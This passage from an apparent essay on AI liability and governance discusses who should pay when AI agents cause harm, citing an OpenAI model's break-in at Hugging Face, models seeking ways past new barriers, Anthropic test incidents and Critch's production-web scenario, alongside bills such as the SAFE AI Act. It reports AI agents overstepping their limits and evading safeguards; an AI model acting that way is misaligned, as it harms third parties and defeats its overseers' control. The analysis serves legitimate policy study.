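OpenAI couldn't excuse itself by saying that a whole network, and not the company, produced the Hugging Face break-in. That would be partly true, but one contributor's responsibility doesn't shrink as others are added. If three factories poison a river, courts in many countries can make any one of them pay for all the damage and leave it to recover shares from the other two. OpenAI had also chosen several parts of this network, including the tasks and the reduced safeguards. Even by Bennett's standard, a company that puts an assemblage together has a great deal to answer for.

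The excuse is stronger in the production web, where one firm among thousands can correctly say that a rival would have taken its place. But this supports a rule that binds every firm, and it gives no firm a reason to oppose that rule.

A company can also blame the model, as Timaite and Castelle predicted some would. Malm reserves agency for beings that project themselves into the future, to keep people from shifting blame onto things. But an AI agent that plans a break-in comes closer to meeting that definition than a meteorite does, although Malm can still deny that it has a mind. If blame simply followed agency, a developer whose model planned better would have a better excuse.

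Blame doesn't have to follow agency in that way. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even though the employee has a mind and plans of her own. So a critic of AI companies can admit, without excusing anyone, that models act. Knowing who acted helps explain what went wrong and predict what the system might do next. Who should pay depends on other things, such as who could have prevented the harm, who profited from the risk and who has any money. Since a model has no money, payment would have to come from someone else, such as the developer, who can at least buy insurance.

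### A bill that would make developers pay

Lawmakers have begun to treat where danger comes from and who answers for it as separate questions. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, proposed by US House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

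The proposal is not law. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Two days later, Hashim and colleagues still described it as a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment. They also note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Under the liability rule, it wouldn't help OpenAI to say that the model acted by itself or that many things contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge, because its testers did ask for an attack, though not on real organisations. A court would have to decide whether an intended kind of attack on an unintended victim counts as an unintended action. The outside firm that helped to run the tests might also be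 partly liable.

European politicians are having a similar argument. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible, including for harm during testing and before a product is on sale. In the United States, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

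A liability rule of this kind applies only when an identifiable model has taken an identifiable action. There may be no such action in the production web, where every program could do what its owner asked while harm built up from millions of lawful transactions. When three copies of a model approve the same faulty change, both the model and the action are identifiable, but the developer may reply that the customer should have used a second checker.

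### Stopping a system or changing what surrounds it

Someone who fears a single system with a bad goal will want the power to stop it, retrain it or keep it from being released. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls this authority "targeted" and ties it to a "serious and immediate danger". The power suits a case such as a model breaking into hospitals, but a slow change in which no single month looks like an emergency would probably never trigger it.

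For that kind of change, Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, though he grants that nobody knows what level is tolerable. One part of the SAFE AI Act comes close to this. It would let CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could apply to all the leading companies at once, so a company that slowed down wouldn't fall behind the others.

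Under Bennett's theory, we should also change the arrangement, but, as with the blackout, the theory doesn't specify which part to change first. Critch's approach is more useful because a control loop has places where someone can interrupt it. If firms drop human approval because rivals have dropped it, a rule requiring it everywhere removes their reason for doing so.

Each remedy can fail where the other is needed. If a regulator shut down one firm's management software in the production web, a competitor would sell the firm a replacement within weeks. If a laboratory puts a new barrier around a system that is pursuing a goal, the system may look for a way past it, as OpenAI's models did. Changing the surroundings can still help a lot, as it did when OpenAI reran its hacking test. But if the original rate were one attempt per thousand tasks, even a hundredfold reduction would leave ten attempts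 per million, and a large company's models may carry out millions of tasks.

Replacing one part of a system at a time can show where a goal lies and sometimes which remedy is needed. If a different model takes over the same role and the harm continues, retraining the first model would not have been enough. Researchers can't run this test on a whole economy, but they could build a simulated market, have different companies' models run the firms, and vary how much the market rewards speed. If firms dropped their human checks whenever the reward was high enough, regardless of which models ran them, that would be good evidence for Critch's explanation. If only one company's models did so, that company would need to explain why its models behaved differently.
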